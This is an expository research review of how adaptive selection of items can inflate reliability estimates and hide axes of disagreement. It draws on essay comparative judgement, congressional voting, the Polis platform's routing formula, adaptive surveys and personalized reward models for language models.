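The SSR was 0.97 in the adaptive arm and 0.70 in the random arm. Vitello and Bramley used the all-play-all comparisons to measure how far the adaptive scale had stretched, and estimated its reliability at 0.82. They later revised the 0.82 to 0.84 and the 0.70 to 0.72. With a reliability of 0.84, error made up 16% of the variance, compared with the 3% implied by the adaptive SSR.

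The corrected value is still higher than the random arm's, so adaptive pairing may have produced a real gain. But the arms used different judges, and the adaptive arm had slightly more judgements per essay, so the difference may have other causes. The random arm's scale also correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one by the same candidate.

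Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed the data with several penalties. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores.

| Method | Adaptive arm | Random arm | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| As originally reported | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Penalty based on share of wins | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Penalty based on predicted wins against all essays | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| The same, but stronger | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

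In the original analysis, the adaptive arm's variance was about seven times the random arm's. The SSR values imply an average squared standard error of about 0.65 in the adaptive arm and 0.88 in the random arm, a difference of only about a quarter, so the adaptive arm's high SSR came mostly from its larger variance. SSR was even higher for the adaptive arm alone than for all the data combined, which means an analyst could have raised the reported reliability by discarding more than half of the judgements.

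The choice of penalty changes the combined estimate by less than a fifth, but it changes the adaptive estimate by more than a factor of three. With selected data, much of the apparent scale therefore depends on the penalty, an assumption that the judgements hardly constrain.

### Reliability without adaptive pairing

The SSR also has problems when pairs are chosen at random. Crompvoets and colleagues simulated sets of 20 to 100 items with true variances from 0 to 3, and repeated each combination of set size and variance 100 times. Pairs were random except for an initial chain that linked all the items. They recalculated the SSR after every comparison until each item had appeared 200 times.

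The variance of the scores took an average of 24 to 119 comparisons per item, depending on the set, to get close to its true value. The SSR usually became accurate sooner because errors in its two components partly offset each other. But when 30 items had no real differences, it overstated reliability until each item had about 25 comparisons. Crompvoets and colleagues recommend at least 41 comparisons per item, compared with an earlier suggestion of 12. Their figure allows the SSR to fall up to 0.10 below the true reliability. Reducing that margin to 0.05 would take 72 comparisons per item.

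Crompvoets and colleagues consider the SSR usable if the pairs are not chosen adaptively, the true variance is at least 1, and the raters share the same underlying scale. The last condition matters most for a project that looks for axes of disagreement, because it expects its raters to violate that condition. If half of the raters reward style and half reward argument, the essays have no single true order. Crompvoets and colleagues list such differences among the situations in which the SSR may be too high.

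### Replies and repairs

The criticism changed practice. Hamilton and Tawn report that Digital Assess, which offers adaptive judging software, made its pairing less adaptive. No More Marking, which runs the largest comparative judgement platform, stopped investigating an adaptive scheme of its own. Hamilton and Tawn regret this caution because adaptive pairing extracts more information per judgement, and they think the solution is better estimation.

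Richard Kimbell, who researched adaptive judgement, also defended it. RM Compare, which sells adaptive judgement software, says in its post *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* that Kimbell and others worked with platform developers to refine the pairing algorithms and urged users to read the SSR in context. The post accepts that the early inflation was real, but cites studies led by Wang and Zheng on spoken language tests, in which high SSR values were associated with strong split-half reliability and agreement with expert judgements based on detailed marking criteria.

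The agreement with expert marks is good evidence because those marks do not depend on the pairing algorithm. Split-half reliability is weaker evidence if both halves come from one adaptive schedule. In the coin-flip example with two blocks, if an analyst randomly divided each essay's judgements into two halves and fitted a scale to each, the scales would correlate at about 0.43, because an essay that was lucky overall meets lucky opponents in both halves. The standard adjustment for halving the data raises this to 0.60, which equals the inflated SSR. The example of taxes and farm animals had a similar problem because both halves shared the leading axis.

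RM Compare also recommends an SSR of 0.8 for high-stakes assessments as a buffer against remaining inflation. The higher threshold helps only if the pairing algorithm has already removed most of the inflation, because Bramley and Wheadon's random data produced an SSR above 0.8.

Hamilton and Tawn propose repairs that address the cause more directly. A common penalty shrinks scores according to each essay's share of wins. Under adaptive pairing, strong essays are compared with other strong essays and win only about half the time, so this penalty barely affects them. The penalty that worked better treats each essay as having also won and lost a small fraction of a comparison against every other essay. These imaginary results include pairs from opposite ends of the scale, which adaptive pairing rarely compares.

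Their preferred method estimates the inflation by simulation:

1. Fit the scores to the real judgements.
2. Treat those scores as true and simulate the assessment again, keeping the original first round but letting the pairing rule choose the later ones.
3. Refit the scores and record how far they have moved.
4. Repeat many times, then subtract the average movement from the original scores.

In simulations, this method removed almost all the bias under both random and Swiss pairing. It requires the exact pairing rule, which wasn't available for the GCSE essays, so Hamilton and Tawn couldn't apply it to them. An annotation project could keep a copy of its own selection rule and run the same procedure. But the simulated judgements come from the fitted model and contain only the axes it already has, so the method could correct the strength of a known axis but would not reveal a missing one.

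### From one scale to several axes

These studies show that a reliability estimate can rise because of how a program chose its comparisons. They do not test whether selection hides a dimension, because they involved only one scale.

The mechanism also depends on judgements being relative. A Bradley-Terry score is measured only against the scores of other essays, so a group that scores too high by luck can stay too high. If raters instead score each statement from 1 to 7, new ratings will tend to lower an estimate that was high by luck. The inflation is therefore more directly relevant to projects that collect pairwise preferences between responses.

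Projects that use ratings can still have the broader problem that judgements within one group do not measure its distance from another group. In the worked example, even an accurate reliability coefficient for the tax axis would not be evidence that the basis is complete.

### What reaches a vote

A legislature's roll-call records form a table of people by items, showing how each legislator voted on each item. In *Setting the Legislative Agenda*, Talbert and Potoski (2002) cite work by Poole and Rosenthal in which one or two dimensions accounted for about 90% of voting decisions in the US Congress. But members can vote only on items that reach the floor, and committees and party leaders have a large influence on which items do.

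If the majority party agrees on taxes but is divided over abortion, its leaders would rather hold votes on taxes, which they can win. If they keep abortion off the floor, the voting record will show one dimension even though the members differ along two. *Lawmaking and Roll Calls* (Clinton, 2007) describes the resulting circularity, in which scholars test theories of lawmaking with votes that partly result from what the theories are meant to explain.

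A good one-dimensional fit doesn't rule this out. Talbert and Potoski quote a result from Snyder (1992), in *Committee Power, Structure-Induced Equilibria, and Roll Call Voting*, that a well-chosen single dimension classifies 78% to 87% of the votes correctly even when members differ along two to four dimensions. That is comparable to the fit in most of the relevant studies. Part of this accuracy is easy to achieve, since on a vote that splits 60–40, predicting that every member joins the winning side is right 60% of the time.

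Talbert and Potoski studied cosponsorship because members sign on to bills early in the process, before leaders have narrowed the agenda. They applied the same scaling method to cosponsorship and floor votes in the House of Representatives from 1993 to 1997. Floor votes had one dimension, which followed party and ideology, while cosponsorship had three to five. One cosponsorship dimension set crime control and foreign affairs against civil rights, and another concerned farming and the environment.

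Of the roll-call studies, this one comes closest to comparing a selected set of items with a broader pool. The comparison is imperfect because the activity also changes, from voting to cosponsoring. Talbert and Potoski note that members face less pressure from party leaders when they cosponsor, so some of the extra dimensions may reflect freer choices on the same issues. Failing to sign a bill is also weaker evidence of opposition than voting against it.

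In *Partisan Agenda Control and the Dimensionality of Congress* (2014), Dougherty, Lynch and Madonna compared measures of party control with measures of how one-dimensional House voting was between 1875 and 1997, both for single votes and for whole Congresses. They argue that agenda control, exercised partly through the committee that sets the terms of debate, can make a multidimensional Congress look more one-dimensional. However, these historical correlations cannot easily separate control from cohesion, because a party whose members already agree may find it easier both to control the agenda and to vote as a bloc.

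### Axes that come and go with the agenda

Ringenberg's master's thesis, *Dimensionality in Congressional Voting* (2012), followed particular issues over time. It places each House vote in a two-dimensional space and draws the line that best separates yes from no. A vertical line means only the main left–right axis matters, and a horizontal line means only the other axis does.

Before 1979, the lines for civil rights votes were about 14 degrees flatter than those for typical votes. Afterwards the difference disappeared. There were almost no abortion votes between 1979 and 1991, but once they became more common, their lines were consistently flatter than average. Gun control votes departed sharply from the main axis in 1995 and 1996. The next three Congresses held 0, 21 and 0 votes on gun control.

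Ringenberg thinks members' views on guns and abortion probably stayed the same while the agenda changed, though the thesis does not test this and some of its estimates rest on few votes. If so, these issues resemble the farm-animal statements in the worked example, because a contrast can disappear from the data while people's views still differ. Civil rights seems to be a different case. Votes on it continued but came to line up with the main axis, so the loss of that dimension may have been a real change.

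Data may also look low-dimensional because they were pooled. In *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered*, Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl (2016) analysed votes from 1955 to 2008 separately by bill and policy area. They found that voting patterns within a bill were usually complex, and that combining votes across more bills made the left–right axis look more dominant.

This can happen even if nobody keeps an issue off the agenda. Suppose there are ten equally common topics, and half of the variance on each comes from a shared left–right axis and half from an axis specific to the topic. Within one topic, a second axis explains the remaining 50%. In the pooled data, each extra axis explains only 5%, so an analyst who stops adding axes when the gains become small may report only one. The effective dimension, however, would be higher in the pool (about 3.6) than within each topic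 (2).

An annotation project could make the same mistake with randomly chosen items. For example, adding a third axis brings very little improvement in the Community Notes data, but there could still be several axes that each matter on only one subject.

Party leaders who control the agenda keep an issue off the floor because they know it divides their members, whereas a plug-in rule neglects a contrast because the model doesn't capture it. If a model correctly predicted a wide split over abortion, the rule would send abortion items to raters first. The scaling models fit to roll-call votes also don't influence which vote comes next, so this evidence concerns how item selection affects the number of axes and doesn't test the feedback from model to selection.

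Legislators can also force a neglected issue onto the agenda. Ringenberg describes how 40 moderate Democrats held up President Obama's health care bill over abortion funding until Speaker Nancy Pelosi allowed a vote on a restrictive amendment. The amendment passed with the support of 64 Democrats, some with voting records to the left of Obama's. Raters who see only the items a program sends them have no comparable way to raise a contrast missing from those items, so the project has to look for missing contrasts itself, for instance with a random audit set.

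## Polis and adaptive opinion surveys

Polis is an open-source web platform on which people answer a broad question by submitting short statements and voting on each other's. Activists, journalists and governments have used it, and its best-known use is in Taiwan's public consultations. The votes influence which statements people see next, much as labels influence which items are annotated next in the labelling cycle. Because participants write the statements, they can also raise a contrast that the existing ones miss.

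### From votes to a plane

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the system they designed. In outline, the cycle is:

1. A participant votes agree (+1), disagree (−1) or pass (0) on a statement.
2. Polis adds the vote to a table with one row per participant and one column per statement, and fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.
3. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the two directions along which the rows vary most. These axes form a plane on which each participant has a position.
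4. Polis gives every statement a priority and draws the participant's next statement at random, with better odds for statements of higher priority.

In the terms used earlier, a participant's position is a pair of rater weights, and each statement has a loading on each axis. The basis always has two axes, no matter how many contrasts the votes contain.

In 2015, close to 2,000 people used Polis to discuss whether Uber should operate in Taiwan. After moderation and the removal of people with fewer than seven votes, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. The first axis separated supporters of Uber from opponents and captured 22% of the variance. The second, which was mostly about regulation, captured 6.2%. The remaining 72% includes noise and may include further contrasts, but the percentage alone does not show how much of it is each.

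Polis did not yet choose statements by priority, so priority selection cannot explain why the first axis dominated. But moderators had already shaped the set of statements by removing about half of the nearly 200 submissions, some because they repeated a view already in the conversation.

### The priority formula

Small and colleagues give the formula that now guides the draw:

priority = [A × (1 − P) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

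N is the number of votes on the statement, A estimates the chance that someone agrees with it, and P estimates the chance that someone passes. *Representative Comments*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, explains that Polis adds 1 to the count of a given vote and 2 to the total, so A is (agree votes + 1) / (N + 2). These imaginary votes keep both estimates moderate when there are few real ones.

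E is the statement's extremity. Small and colleagues define it as the distance from the centre of the plane to an imaginary participant who agreed with this statement and voted on nothing else. Polis moves participants with few votes outwards, to offset the pull of the filled gaps towards the centre. If it treats the imaginary participant in the same way, then

E = √(number of statements) × (1 − average vote) × length of the statement's loadings

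The length combines the loadings on the two axes, and it is zero for a statement whose split is unrelated to either axis. The table gives the priorities of five invented statements in a conversation of 100. The last column shows the chance that each comes next for a participant who has only these five left.

| Statement | Agree / disagree / pass | Extremity | Priority | Chance of coming next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
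| New | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 5.06 | 61% |
| Divisive, far from the centre | 49 / 49 / 0 | 2 | 2.21 | 27% |
| Widely accepted | 88 / 10 / 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 9% |
| Divisive, off the plane | 49 / 49 / 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 3% |
| Mostly passed on | 19 / 19 / 60 | 0 | 0.006 | Under 0.1% |

For the divisive statement far from the centre, A is 50/100, 1 − P is 0.99 and 1 + E is 3. The formula's last factor is practically 1 after 98 votes. The product is therefore 1.485, and squaring it gives a priority of 2.21. The off-plane statement divides people just as evenly but has a ninth of the priority.

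In *Divisiveness/consensus metric in automatic report*, phoqui asked how Polis measures divisiveness. A reply from the project explained that a statement with many agree and disagree votes can score low on extremity if the split does not follow the main axes. Like a plug-in rule with a two-axis model, Polis therefore favours disagreement that its two axes already describe, rather than selecting by predicted disagreement in general.

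The same reply describes extremity more simply, as the length of the statement's entries in the PCA vectors. Without the other two terms in the equation for E, the divisive statement in the table would have an extremity of 0.2, and its advantage over the off-plane statement would fall from a factor of 9 to 1.44. The strength of any feedback therefore depends heavily on whether those terms are included.

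Extremity can also be high when people mostly agree. In *Unexpected behavior in beeswarm (consensus vs divisive) visualization*, a Polis user describes a conversation with 193 voters in which the statement ranked most divisive was one that most people apparently rejected. The (1 − average vote) term may explain this. The term is 1.8 for a statement with an average vote of −0.8 and 0.2 for one with an average of +0.8. An unpopular statement can therefore have nine times the extremity of a popular one with equally long loadings.

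### What the counterweights protect

Polis draws the next statement at random, so the off-plane statement in the table still has a 3% chance of coming next. According to developers' notes from 2026 on the Polis code, the draw covers every statement the participant has not yet voted on, and each statement's chance is proportional to its priority. Squaring the product makes the odds more unequal. Without squaring, the chances of the two divisive statements would differ by a factor of 3.

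The boost for new statements is the strongest counterweight. It multiplies the score inside the brackets by 9 for a statement with no votes, by 3 after ten votes and by 1.5 after twenty. An evenly divisive off-plane statement starts at 5.06 and falls to 1.89 after ten votes and 0.51 after twenty. The boost almost guarantees that a new statement gets its first votes, which may be enough to show that people disagree about it.

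Finding an axis also requires people who voted on several related statements, and they can be rare. If two statements each have 20 votes from random members of a group of 1,000, the expected number of people who voted on both is 0.4. Small and colleagues also note that the boost fades at the same rate in conversations of every size, although the rate should probably depend on size.

Agreement raises a statement's priority because Polis is meant to find common ground as well as divisions. This keeps votes from going only to divisive statements, but directs them to statements that reveal little about how people differ. In the table, the widely accepted statement has three times the priority of the off-plane split. A contrast that only a small minority expresses through agreement is at a further disadvantage.

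Polis gives a statement lower priority when participants often pass on it, because passing suggests that the statement is unclear or irrelevant. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* mentions an unresolved worry that people may also pass on expert opinions because the language is technical. In that case, the rule would reduce the number of votes collected on a real disagreement among the few people who understand the issue.

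### A contrast that misses the plane

In an invented example, a conversation has 30 statements, ten on each of three unrelated contrasts. Each contrast divides people evenly, and everyone votes consistently across its ten statements. The plane can represent only two contrasts, and the third is left out because it shows slightly less variance in the early votes.

Each statement on the plane has a loading of 0.32 and an extremity of 1.73, which gives it a long-run priority of 1.87. Each statement on the third contrast has an extremity of zero and a priority of 0.25. If every later participant votes on ten statements, about 46% of them will vote on each statement on the plane and about 8% on each statement off it. With uniform draws, 33% would vote on each of the 30 statements.

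Filling the gaps with averages then makes the third contrast look even weaker. A filled cell adds no variance, and two statements vary together only through people who voted on both. For a contrast with ten statements,

variance along the axis = share who voted on one statement + 9 × share who voted on both statements in a pair

This gives 0.46 + 9 × 0.20, or about 2.3, for each contrast on the plane, and 0.08 + 9 × 0.006, or about 0.13, for the missing one. The contrasts are equally strong in the population, but this one now appears to have about a seventeenth of the variance of the others.

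An analyst who looked beyond the first two axes might still miss the missing contrast. The gaps in the votes also create 18 minor axes, each with a variance of about 0.26 in this example, and the contrast would rank 21st, behind all of them. The conversation would appear to have two real axes followed by noise. The example therefore shows apparent compactness as well as label concentration and starvation, even though it has no deterministic rule and every statement receives some votes.

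The example leaves out the boost for new statements, which matters more in small conversations, and uses the larger of the two versions of extremity. With the simpler version, about 38% of participants would vote on each statement on the plane and 24% on each statement off it, and the missing contrast would still stand out as the third axis. Participants could also write more statements about the neglected subject, each of which would receive its own boost, and together these would add variance along the missing axis. A contrast that people care enough to write about therefore has a better chance of being detected on Polis than in a fixed pool.

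The way Polis updates its map can also create apparent stability. Polis changes the number of opinion groups only after a new number has come out best four times in a row, which keeps the display from changing too often. According to the developers' notes on Polis, conversations with more than 10,000 participants or 5,000 statements are also smoothed in another way. The program repeatedly analyses a random sample of participants and moves the axes 1% of the way towards the result. After the default 100 repetitions, the old axes still have about 37% of the weight. This makes the map easier to follow, but it also makes the axes look more stable.

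### The claim about overfitting

The Computational Democracy Project says that comment routing, its name for the selection method, ensures that Polis "does not overfit to what it already knows". The project's page lists the factors in the routing formula but gives no vote data to support the claim. *Semi Randomly*, another of the project's pages, says that any approved statement may reach any participant at any time, to ensure an even spread of votes.

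The formula supports the first half of that explanation better than the second, because every statement keeps some chance of being drawn but the votes need not be spread evenly, as the 46% and 8% in the example show. Small and colleagues are more cautious than the project's pages. They call the routing "somewhat ad hoc and heuristic" and say that it violates the assumptions behind their correction for missing votes, because statements with high loadings tend to come first. They analyse the Uber conversation in detail, but it predates routing and so cannot be used to test it.

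The question was still open in 2025, when Colin Megill, one of the platform's designers, discussed a change to the code under the name colinmegill. He described bias in routing as foundational to the technology. He suggested a possible mix of 30% statements on topics chosen by the participant, 30% statements of global importance and 30% weighted random draws, which he thought would be a good test for a future paper. The code change also replaced extremity on the plane with a measure based on opinion groups. Polis forms those groups from positions on the plane, so a split unrelated to the plane would probably still score low.

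The published material describes the parts of the loop and several safeguards against it, but it doesn't establish whether Polis has missed an axis in a real conversation. Testing that would require some votes collected without priorities. Polis may already have produced some, because the server gives every statement the same weight when no priorities are available, which happens with the newer Python version of the analysis, according to the developers' notes. The organisers of a large conversation could also randomly assign participants to weighted or uniform draws and compare the axes from the two groups directly.

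Checking raw vote variance takes less work. If a statement has an even split but low extremity, the plane does not explain the split. Several such statements could point to a missing axis if the same people tend to vote together on them, but a single one could just be ambiguous.

### Choosing questions by what remains unknown

Active matrix factorization, the survey method of Zhang and colleagues, takes its loadings from earlier respondents who answered nearly every question. For each new respondent, it picks the question that leaves the smallest total variance in the estimates of that person's weights.

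Suppose there are two axes, each with a variance of 1, and the noise variance is also 1. Question X has a loading of 2 on the first axis, and question Y has a loading of 1 on the second. After an answer to X, the remaining variances are 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and 1, for a total of 1.2. Another question like X would reduce the total to 1.11, while Y would reduce it to 0.7. The rule therefore picks Y, even though the predicted disagreement on Y is a quarter of that on X.

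Polis doesn't adjust its statement priorities to a participant's earlier votes, except to exclude statements they have already voted on. Someone who has voted on five statements about the same contrast is still likely to be shown a sixth.

Zhang and colleagues tested their rule on a Facebook survey with 11,793 respondents and 53 questions, and on the 2012, 2016 and 2018 editions of the Cooperative Congressional Election Survey, which had between 54,535 and 64,600 respondents. They learned the loadings from half of the respondents and simulated shorter surveys on the rest, holding out a random fifth of each person's answers to measure prediction error. They compared the rule with a random question order for each respondent and, for the election surveys, with the original order.

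On the 2016 survey, active selection predicted the missing answers better than either order when the survey was short or of medium length. It matched 20 random questions with nearly half as many. The three methods converged once respondents had answered about two-thirds of the questions. Zhang and colleagues also report gains from a live experiment on Facebook that compared active selection with random and expert-designed orders.

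The model used four axes. Prediction error was higher with two axes and no lower with eight. In the 2016 data, the third and fourth axes distinguished people who didn't fit the usual party pattern, such as social conservatives who supported environmental policies. A two-dimensional map like the one in Polis would not have shown those differences.

Some questions remained hard to predict even when the model had all of a person's other answers. Zhang and colleagues advise asking such questions directly if accurate answers matter, wherever they rank. This advice addresses a gap in the ranking rule, which puts questions with loadings near zero last even if people are deeply divided over them. Zhang and colleagues could identify the hard-to-predict questions because their respondents had answered almost the whole survey, with only 1.5% of the 2016 answers missing.

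They also tried replacing 5% of the active choices with random questions. Prediction did not improve, but the loadings were fixed, so the extra answers could not have corrected them.

None of these simulations uses the shortened surveys to estimate the next set of loadings, but the differences between years suggest what could happen if they did. In 2012, the active ranking passed over abortion and the environment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be because that year's survey had too few questions about them to shape the axes. In 2016, both topics were among the first ten questions. If the organisers had used the 2012 ranking to shorten the later surveys, they might have dropped the questions that made those topics prominent four years later.

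## Preference data and reward bases for language models

Zhang and colleagues kept the question loadings fixed when they chose survey questions for a new respondent. Some methods for adapting chatbots to individual users use the same design, but also have a program write the questions.

Chatbot developers often train a reward model, which scores responses and learns its scores from people's choices between pairs of them. A standard reward model scores a response the same way for everyone. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, whose method is known as PReF, instead learn a few base rewards that all users share and a separate set of weights for each user:

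reward for a user = sum over base rewards of (user's weight × value of that base reward for the response)

Preference data also fits in a table of raters by items, where each item is a pair of responses and its loadings are the differences between their base rewards. Suppose the base rewards measure length and formality, and one response scores one point higher on length and two points lower on formality than the other. A user with weights of 1 and 0.5 has no preference, because 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0. For a user with weights of 1 and −0.5, the difference in reward is 2, so the user chooses that response about 88% of the time.

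A neural network calculates the base rewards from the text, so a project can predict how users will disagree about a pair that nobody has judged. For a new user, LoRe and PReF keep the base rewards fixed and learn only the user's weights on them.

### PReF's query rule

PReF shows a new user two responses at a time. After each choice, it updates the user's weights and the amount of information it has about each one:

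information about a weight = penalty + sum over answers of p × (1 − p) × (difference in base reward)²

Here p is the predicted chance that the user picks the first response, and the penalty is the strength of the regularisation. The full calculation also allows for answers that depend on several weights at once. PReF then finds the direction in which the weights are least certain. It steers a language model to write two responses, one with base rewards half a unit along that direction and the other with base rewards half a unit the opposite way.

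Suppose the penalty is 0.5 and a user has judged eight pairs, where the two responses in each pair differ by one point in length and are equal in formality. If every choice was close to a coin flip, each one adds 0.25, so the information is 2.5 for the length weight and 0.5 for the formality weight. The next pair therefore differs only in formality, and eight such pairs would make the information equal for the two weights.

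The rule therefore selects questions by uncertainty about one user rather than by predicted disagreement between users, and it moves away from contrasts it has already measured. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

However, PReF can only ask about differences that its learned base rewards capture. Suppose users also differ over whether a response should have a religious tone, and neither base reward depends on tone. Two responses that differ only in tone have the same length and formality, so the pair's uncertainty score is zero, however little anyone knows about the user's views on religion. The direction that PReF looks for is a list of numbers, one per base reward, so it has no entry for tone. The generated responses may also differ in tone, but the model will attribute any effect of tone on the user's choice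 to formality or noise.

These questions do not create a feedback loop, because each answer changes only one user's weights. They would create one if developers added the answers to the training data and refitted the base rewards. Adaptive answers could soon make up much of that data. PReF's larger training set has about 110,000 choices, and 15 answers from each of 7,300 new users would double it. If 5% of the original pairs differed in religious tone and almost none of the new ones did, the share of pairs that differed in this way would fall to about 2.5%. Bose and colleagues name online training "with explorative data collection" as a future direction for LoRe. Such a system could feed answers back into the base rewards, but exploring beyond the current base rewards might keep them from narrowing.

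Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer answered 15 chosen questions and then judged 15 pairs of responses, one from OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other a revision adapted to the volunteer's weights. The adapted version won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. Some volunteers almost always preferred it, while others were nearly indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the base rewards covered too few attributes to include one that mattered to everybody.

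The 67% does not measure how much the volunteers differed from each other, because the alternative was a default response rather than one adapted to somebody else. If most volunteers liked more confident answers, for example, responses adapted to that shared taste would also have beaten the default.

### The eigenvalue elbow

A developer must choose how many base rewards to learn. A larger number can describe finer differences between users but requires more answers to estimate. Using data based on PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, Shenfeld and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond six base rewards when each user gave 40 answers.

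Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar number by examining the eigenvalues of the table of choices. Each eigenvalue measures how much the table varies along one axis. Sorted from largest to smallest, the eigenvalues fall steeply and then level off at a bend called the elbow. The elbow was also near six, so they suggest using it to choose the number of base rewards without training many models.

But an eigenvalue depends on how many items bring out a contrast as well as on how much people differ. Suppose 600 users judge 600 pairs, and each pair brings out one of six equally strong contrasts. On each pair, the contrast adds 1 to the variance of the answers and noise adds 4. The values in the table below come from a standard approximation for large random matrices.

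| | Evenly spread pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on each of five contrasts | 100 | About 119 |
| Pairs on the remaining contrast | 100 | 3 |
| Eigenvalue for each of the five | About 108 | About 128 |
| Eigenvalue for the remaining one | About 108 | Lost in the noise |
| Largest eigenvalue from noise alone | About 16 | About 16 |
| Position of the elbow | After six | After five |

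The users are the same in both columns. The elbow is slightly sharper with selected pairs because the five remaining eigenvalues are further above the noise. An analyst could easily take this as confirmation that five base rewards are enough. Answers to PReF's own questions would tend to support whatever number the developer had already chosen. For example, questions spread over six base rewards reveal six contrasts, so a table built from the answers would probably have its elbow at six again.

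The original elbow also depends on how Shenfeld and colleagues built their data. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so different people rarely judged the same pair, and PReF needs that overlap. The researchers therefore kept 2,262 prompts they considered controversial, had a language model rewrite each response to suit a randomly chosen participant, and asked GPT-4o to play 50 participants for each pair. Six bases may describe well how GPT-4o acts out written profiles when it judges contrasting responses to controversial prompts. The diminishing returns come from the same data, so they are not an independent check.

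Even with perfect data, the number of base rewards depends on how the model defines a weight. LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so with a single base reward every user has the same preferences. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, compared LoRe with a model that allows negative weights, using simulated users who often disagreed. With one base reward, LoRe's accuracy was 0.51, no better than chance, while the other model's was 0.89. LoRe needed two base rewards to reach the same level. A single contrast between people who like long responses and people who dislike them therefore requires two base rewards in LoRe but only one in the other model.

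### A test of the individual weights

Eldagla and colleagues wanted to know whether real preference data support individual weights at all. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each user's weights into two parts:

user's weights = weights shared by the population + the user's own deviation

After fitting the model, they set every deviation to zero and checked whether the model predicted held-out choices any worse. An existing reward model had converted each response into a list of 4,096 numbers, and they learned the base rewards from these lists.

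On 200 English-speaking annotators from the Community Alignment dataset, the deviations changed accuracy by −0.0007, with a standard deviation of 0.0019. The shared part raised accuracy from 0.64 for the existing reward model to 0.67. Removing the penalty on the deviations or restricting the analysis to the 37 people with at least 250 choices each made no difference. Adapting to new people lowered accuracy from 0.666 to 0.654 with five choices from each person, and to 0.661 with 50. On PRISM, a person's own fitted direction predicted their choices about as well as a randomly chosen other person's direction did.

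This could mean that the method fails to detect real differences, so the researchers tested it on planted ones. They split PRISM's users into two groups with opposite preferences along a chosen direction and altered the data to match. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 0.54 without the planted preference to 0.83 with it. Accuracy was 0.88 using each user's own direction and 0.57 using a single direction fitted to everyone.

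The planted preference was strong, however. Even the weaker of the two strengths tested was half as large as the typical difference between two responses. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, only about 1/64 of a difference normally lies along a random direction, so this was about 32 times the usual amount. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not rule out weaker preferences, or preferences represented differently in the data. They tested one existing reward model and two real datasets. Even with simulated users whose preferences they had designed, the method matched only about half of the users to their own direction.

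The result is hard to reconcile with Bose and colleagues' report that LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a single reward model. Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in LoRe's released code, which stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, so the rejected responses could be identified by their brackets and quotation marks. When they corrected this, held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, the level of the existing reward model. They say that correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that the bug affected the published figures.

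The bug also made every base reward converge on the single direction that represented the formatting difference, so the basis looked compact for a reason unrelated to people's values. The held-out data had the same formatting and so could not reveal the problem. Similarly, held-out labels from a selected stream could not reveal the missing axis in the worked example.

### Stability of the shared direction

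Eldagla and colleagues also measured how much the shared direction changed between fits. A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles.

| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Ten random starting points, same data | 0.9999 |
| Five divisions into training and test data | 0.86 |
| Separate halves of the users | 0.37 |
| PRISM and Community Alignment | 0.03 |

*The first three rows use 941 Community Alignment users. The last comes from a separate analysis with fewer of them.*

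Checking only the starting points would make the direction look almost perfectly stable, but the low cosine between halves of the users exaggerates the change. The directions from the two halves scored held-out pairs very similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, and predicted them about equally well. The 4,096 numbers overlap so much that quite different combinations of them can give nearly the same ranking. It is therefore safer to compare two sets of axes by their predictions on a common set of items than by the axes themselves.

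The predictions also changed between datasets. The direction learned from PRISM had an accuracy of 0.60 on Community Alignment, compared with 0.64 for the existing reward model and 0.71 for the direction learned from Community Alignment itself. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the items, because the people, prompts and responses all differ between the datasets. It also concerns the preferences people share, so it does not show that axes of disagreement behave the same way.

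### Why the null result does not implicate selection

Neither dataset came from a cycle in which a fitted model predicted where raters would disagree and chose the next items. Individual differences may be missing because the datasets lack items that would have revealed them, but the result does not show that a selection rule caused this.

The pattern also differs from what the feedback loop would produce. A loop that concentrates labels on a known contrast should make at least that contrast easy to detect, but Eldagla and colleagues found no axis of disagreement that improved prediction in these data.

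Several other explanations are plausible. PRISM has few choices per person. The existing reward model learned from pooled preferences, so its 4,096 numbers may carry little information about qualities on which people differ. Many choices may also depend mostly on which response is better written. To separate these explanations from the effect of selection, the same people would need to label both selected and randomly drawn items.

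The result matters for any project that plans to select items by predicted disagreement. If the individual deviations are mostly noise, they still produce a predicted split on every pair, and a plug-in rule would send raters the pairs where the noise happened to be greatest. More labels might correct the deviations, but the initial ranking would not reflect real differences.

### How projects look for differences

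Several of these datasets were designed to favour variety or controversy, but none used a model of rater differences to select items on which raters were predicted to disagree.

| Data | What the project varied or favoured | What guided the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Responses that reflect different values | An instruction to a language model |
| PluriHarms | Prompts of moderate harmfulness | Harm grades assigned by a language model |
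| PReF's version of PRISM | Controversial prompts, contrasting responses | A filter applied before learning the base rewards |
| PReF's questions to new users | Pairs that differ along an uncertain direction | Uncertainty about one user's weights |

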